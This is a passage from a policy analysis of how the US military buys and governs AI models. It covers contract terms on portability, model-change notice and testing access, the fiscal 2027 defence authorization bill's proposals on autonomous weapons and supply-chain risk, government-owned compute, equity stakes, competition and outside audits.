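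These agreements are meant to reduce dependence on traditional contractors by making it easier for other firms to sell to the military. It is hard to say how much they have helped with AI, since the leading developers might have signed ordinary contracts anyway. But officials lose the standard protections unless they negotiate them back, and a small early award can give a company a lasting position. Congress may want to know more about how officials use these agreements, since the Senate committee's version of this year's defence authorization bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), has a section on reporting about them. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that lawmakers also worry that the Pentagon has not made enough use of the flexibility they have given it.

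Congress has also loosened the ordinary contracting rules. Suppliers on larger contracts must give the government cost figures and certify their accuracy, so that it can recover money if the figures are wrong. The threshold for this duty rises from $2.5 million to $10 million for defence contracts signed after 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Full coverage by the government's cost accounting standards now starts at $100 million, up from $50 million.

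The watchdog group POGO had urged Congress to strengthen the law on certified costs. The change matters little for a standard chatbot subscription, because officials can look up what other customers pay. A classified edition has no other customers, so the company's cost figures may be the only check on its price.

### Data rights, notice and testing

A buyer can change suppliers more easily if it can take its work to the new one. The House and Senate versions of the authorization bill would both make government purpose rights the default in contracts, as Field explains. These rights let the government use and modify technical material and give it to another contractor for government work, but not for commercial sale. The Senate Armed Services Committee said in June that its version would also make contractors justify any restrictions on technical data. At present, officials often have to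 show why a restriction is wrong.

This would help most with software that an integrator builds for the military, such as the workflows around a model, and probably much less with the model itself, which a developer licenses on commercial terms. The Senate version does not address how the rights would apply to commercial suppliers and subcontractors, through which models often reach the military.

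Contracts need more specific terms on portability. A useful exit clause would cover prompts, agents, records of past answers and the tests that the old model passed, all in formats another company can read. It would also cover the definitions in a data platform. The Senate committee's summary calls for a strategy to link the ontologies behind the services' operational maps. If that worked, the military could connect a rival's platform to Palantir's without first converting everything, although someone would still have to maintain the links.

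Requiring notice before a model changes would address a different problem, the military's dependence on the developer's release schedule. The Pentagon already decides when to install new versions on classified networks, but on its unclassified portal, Google released a new Gemini model to staff on the same day as to the public. Staff had built 100,000 agents on the portal by August. If only 1% of them matter and each takes two hours to check, a new model creates 2,000 hours of work, about a year's work for one person. With 30 days' notice, 12 people could finish before the change, but the notice would achieve very little without staff to do the checks.

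The supplier might instead keep the old version running for a few months. That is safer for users, but it ties up chips that the supplier could use for other customers, and somebody has to pay for them.

Toh and Ayoub want contracts to give the Pentagon enough data for audits. The contracts could require access to the exact version of the product the military will use, with permission to test it by attacking it and to share the results within the government. Developers have reason to resist, because testers may learn how the product works or find embarrassing faults. The testing office is also short of staff, which limits the value of access.

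All these terms reduce a supplier's profit. In the earlier example, the developer made a $40 million annual profit on its military contract. It would accept portability and testing terms that cost it $10 million, but it would leave if they cost $50 million.

### Why contracts are a weak substitute for public rules

Lawfare's *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) argues that procurement contracts are a poor way to make public policy on military AI. Toh and Mullins, who link to the article, write that the deals the Pentagon made after its break with Anthropic appear to give the Pentagon more control over how it uses the models. The events of 2026 support the article's argument.

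Normally, only the parties to a contract can enforce it. The surveillance language that OpenAI obtained protects Americans, but an American who thinks the Pentagon has broken it probably could not sue under the contract. The parties can also change a contract privately. OpenAI and the Pentagon rewrote theirs within three days to strengthen its protections, and could presumably weaken them as quickly. Much of the text is secret, so voters cannot judge what their government has agreed to.

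A statute also has the advantage of applying to every supplier. Anthropic lost its place after insisting on a limit that its competitors were free to drop. If Congress enacted the same limit, no developer would lose business by observing it, and the Pentagon could not seek out a developer that didn't observe it.

The parties to a contract can agree on a new clause in days and write it for one particular model. Congress usually needs months, and a detailed technical rule may be out of date by the time it takes effect. It therefore makes sense to leave notice periods, data formats and testing access mostly to contracts. Limits on surveillance and the use of force affect people who have no part in the negotiations, so the case for putting those limits in law is much stronger.

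### The fiscal 2027 defence authorization bill

Kraus (2026) notes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most of the successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has taken place within the annual defence authorisation bill. The bill sets policy and authorises spending, but separate appropriations provide the money.

On 8 December 2026, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization bill negotiated from the House and Senate committee versions. Both chambers still had to pass it and the president had to sign it. The Senate committee had approved its version by 18 votes to 9 in June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. The House passed its own by 216 to 212 in July, and an attempt to bring the committee's bill to the Senate floor failed by 50 to 46, as POGO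 reported.

The June provisions in this table are proposals. Negotiators can rewrite or drop anything in either version, so a provision's appearance in a committee's draft does not show that it stayed in the bill.

| Subject | Provision | Status on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI security | Department-wide policy, and a framework of security standards for buying AI | Enacted in December 2025 |
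| Contract burdens | Higher thresholds for certified costs and accounting standards | Enacted in December 2025 |
| Semiconductors | Study of the Pentagon's requirements | In the negotiated text |
| Autonomous vessels | Operational requirements for uncrewed surface vessels | In the negotiated text |
| AI data security | Pilot programme on automated tools | In the negotiated text |
| Autonomous weapons and military AI | Human judgement, testing, incident records, ban on AI launching nuclear weapons | Proposed by the Senate committee in June |
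| AI suppliers | Competition in AI procurement, and alternative models on the Pentagon's generative AI platform | Proposed by the Senate committee in June |
| Supply chain risk | A new coordinating cell, and rules on information about risks | Proposed by the Senate committee in June |
| AI incidents and deployment | Incident reporting, and a framework for deploying models rapidly | In a House subcommittee draft |

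Existing law deals mainly with security. Last year's defense authorization act gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a security policy covering AI from development to retirement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* describes another provision, which requires a framework of security standards for AI systems, covering tampering, data theft and supply-chain risks. These rules address the risk that an outsider will corrupt a model, but have little bearing on the risk that the supplier will leave or impose conditions.

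The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the negotiated bill, includes the semiconductor study. This is presumably a version of the study of electronics requirements that the Senate committee had proposed. It would cost little and help with poor planning, which was partly why the intelligence agencies ran short of usable chips in 2026, but it would not give the Pentagon higher priority among TSMC's customers.

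The Senate committee proposed a cell within the Pentagon's industrial policy office to manage supply chain risks in one place. That could help officials find an unwanted product inside a contractor's system, but it would not settle the dispute between the courts about whether an openly stated contract limit makes a supplier a supply chain risk. Congress could settle it by amending the 2018 law to require evidence of bad intent and by creating a separate procedure for products that are merely unreliable. The Pentagon could then exclude a model that did not suit its needs without labelling the developer a security threat.

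### What the Senate's autonomy rules would require

The Senate committee's proposal on autonomous weapons is the most ambitious of the provisions in the table. Pentagon policy already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over such weapons, but nobody has clearly defined the phrase. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes how the committee tried to give it content. Systems would have to:

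- let human operators supervise them, and step in or stop them;
- include fail-safes that allow manual control;
- give controllers enough data to monitor them;
- keep records of the data and logic used to select targets;
- comply with international law, rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

The department would also keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The proposal would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not ban using AI to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would cover.

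These rules would address the military's reliance on suppliers' claims about what their products do. The requirement to record targeting logic would be especially hard to meet with a language model, because the military can log the model's inputs and outputs without knowing why it gave a particular output. Under a strict rule, developers would have to offer better explanations or the Pentagon would exclude their models from target selection, but the rule would change very little if officials accepted any log as sufficient.

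In the proposal, the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of autonomous weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology. The proposal's protections against domestic surveillance were less specific than those other Democratic senators had proposed, which leaves a gap on the subject where contracts have been weakest. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for robust protections in the final bill.

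Enforcement may be the hardest part. The committee assigned the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work in realistic conditions, but the office has lost most of its staff, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. A new legal duty will not produce more tests unless Congress also pays for testers. The negotiated text does contain sections on the office's deputy directors and on regional test hubs, so the negotiators paid some attention to testing.

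### Government-run computing and models

Contracts cannot fix the shortage of chips in buildings approved for secret work, but government-owned data centres would address it. The main proposal is the Pentagon's $29.5 billion AI Arsenal request. The Senate committee added planning measures, including sections on forecasting demand for AI and prototyping secure AI data centres, and asked for a strategy for private data centres on military bases.

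Whether to own or rent depends largely on how much the chips are used. Suppose an accelerator costs $10,000 a year to own, used or not, and renting one costs $20,000 for a full year of use. If the military can rent by the hour, owning is cheaper only when the chip is in use more than half the time. An ordinary office would often save money by renting. On a classified network, though, the military has to pay for idle chips whether it owns or rents them, so much of that saving disappears.

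Owning chips would also give the government a say in which work comes first during a crisis. The main risk is that new models will soon outgrow those chips.

The government could also run its own models. Running or adapting a downloaded model would cost far less than developing a frontier model. The AI Arsenal request is larger than what OpenAI spent on research in 2025, so cost alone does not rule out a public frontier model. But the request covers only buildings and chips. The government would still need researchers, and it would have to spend a similar amount or more every year to keep up. Its model would also lack the civilian users who find many of a model's faults.

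Running or adapting an open-weight model is much easier to justify. Officials can use such a model as a fallback and compare it with a supplier's claims. A government team that regularly adapts and tests models would also know more when it negotiates with OpenAI or Google, and that knowledge may be more useful than the model the team produces. A public model that nobody uses in normal times would probably be a poor fallback, because staff would not have learned its faults.

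### Equity stakes and their conflicts

Buying shares in a supplier gives it money to expand and gives taxpayers part of any profit. Intel announced in August 2025 that the US government would take about 10% of the company for $8.9 billion, of which $3.2 billion came from a programme to make secure chips for the military. The government took no board seat. It wanted to keep an American maker of advanced chips in business, but it is too early to tell whether the investment will give the Pentagon a real alternative to TSMC.

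The Senate committee proposed letting the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, which finances companies in critical industries, also buy shares. Its bill would require the defence secretary to review a company's ownership and any conflicts of interest before investing. Congress would receive notice of investments. The bill would also restrict money for the Economic Defense Unit, an office the committee wants to establish in law, until the secretary certified that the Pentagon held no board seats, votes or other control in any company it part-owned. Williams (2026), in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*, reported that the committee also wanted an oversight board.

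A government that owns part of a supplier has a conflict of interest, because it gains when the supplier wins contracts but also awards those contracts, tests the products and issues export licences. Favouritism is a more realistic danger than overpayment, since a government with a 10% stake would get back at most about $10 million in value from an extra $100 million paid to the company. Officials might hesitate to exclude a company whose shares the government had bought, or to approve a competitor's product, and a rival that lost a contract would have good reason to doubt the result.

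Keeping the Pentagon off the board reduces this danger but also removes most of the control that ownership might have given it. A passive shareholder cannot stop a developer from changing its model or refusing a use. Stakes therefore make more sense for chip plants and other factories that struggle to raise money than for leading model developers. A $1 billion investment would have paid for about 19 days of OpenAI's research at the company's 2025 rate of spending.

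Another of the committee's proposals might push commercial suppliers away. It would bar the Pentagon from signing a contract unless the contractor agreed not to pay dividends or buy back shares, though the secretary could waive this requirement. Elsewhere the summary links such limits to a contractor's plans for more production, which suggests that the committee had weapons makers in mind. A shipbuilder with one main customer might accept the condition, but Microsoft pays dividends from a business that hardly depends on the Pentagon and would probably give up the military contract rather than stop paying them.

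### Competition and exclusive deals

Competition policy addresses the danger that the military will be left without alternatives. The Senate committee's bill had one section on ensuring competition in AI procurement and another on including alternative models in the Pentagon's generative AI platform. The Pentagon had already added ChatGPT and Grok to that platform, GenAI.mil, by the end of August, so the second section would mostly make an existing policy a legal duty that a later secretary could not quietly drop.

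Exclusive deals between suppliers can matter as much as the Pentagon's own choices. If a developer agrees to offer its model through only one cloud, the military cannot move that model to another cloud when the first one fails. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff report, warned that such partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch clouds and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers.

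Antitrust authorities can challenge an exclusive deal or a merger that harms competition, but a case often takes years. The Pentagon could act faster by preferring models that run on at least two accredited clouds. In the earlier example of three models on one cloud, adding a second cloud prevented about 87 hours of complete outage a year. However, cloud companies have put a lot of money and computing power into developers partly to win their business. If exclusivity became less valuable, they might invest less, and the military also benefits from that investment.

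More suppliers also mean more security reviews. Suppose four developers each release a new model every four months, and each release takes a security team three months to review. The Pentagon then has to do 12 reviews a year, enough to occupy three teams full time. If the Army, Navy and Air Force each repeat the work, the Pentagon needs nine teams. Meeting Hegseth's target of 30 days per model would take either more people or a much shorter review.

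The Senate committee tried to reduce this burden by standardising the review process across the services, with common rules and real-time monitoring. It also proposed grants to help small businesses and nontraditional contractors pay for cybersecurity certification. Both ideas seem sensible, since a rule that favours competition will mainly help large companies if only they can afford to qualify. A shared review also carries a risk, because one team's mistake would affect every service.

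A subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee includes both a framework for rapid model deployment and a programme for reporting AI incidents. Faster approval is easier to justify if users report faults promptly and somebody can withdraw a bad model, so the two would work better together than separately.

### Outside audits and the September accord

Outside audits address the Pentagon's reliance on developers for information about their own products. On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. In December Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are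 due by 31 January 2027.

The companies will therefore choose their auditors before the standards are due, and it is not yet clear how strict the auditors or the standards will be. A company that hires its own auditor can also replace one that criticises it too much. Financial auditing has the same weakness, which governments reduce with licensing, liability and public inspection of auditors' work. A voluntary accord has none of these safeguards unless Congress or a contract adds them.

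The list of six companies only partly matches the military's suppliers. Four of the eight companies that agreed in May to put their technology on classified networks have joined. The other four, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Reflection, have not, and neither has Palantir. The audits will therefore cover most of the leading model developers but not the main classified clouds or the integrator behind Maven. Anthropic will hire an auditor even though the Pentagon excludes its products.

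An audit of internal controls can establish whether a company follows its own safety procedures, but checking whether a model recognises a missile launcher requires tests on military data. Auditors without security clearances also will not see how the classified editions work. Clearance takes 243 days on average, according to Dubach, so an auditor that applied on 31 December 2026 would receive it at the end of August 2027, by which time most developers would have released at least one newer model. The Pentagon could shorten the wait by using people who already have clearances, but it would have to check their independence because many of them work for the department or its contractors.
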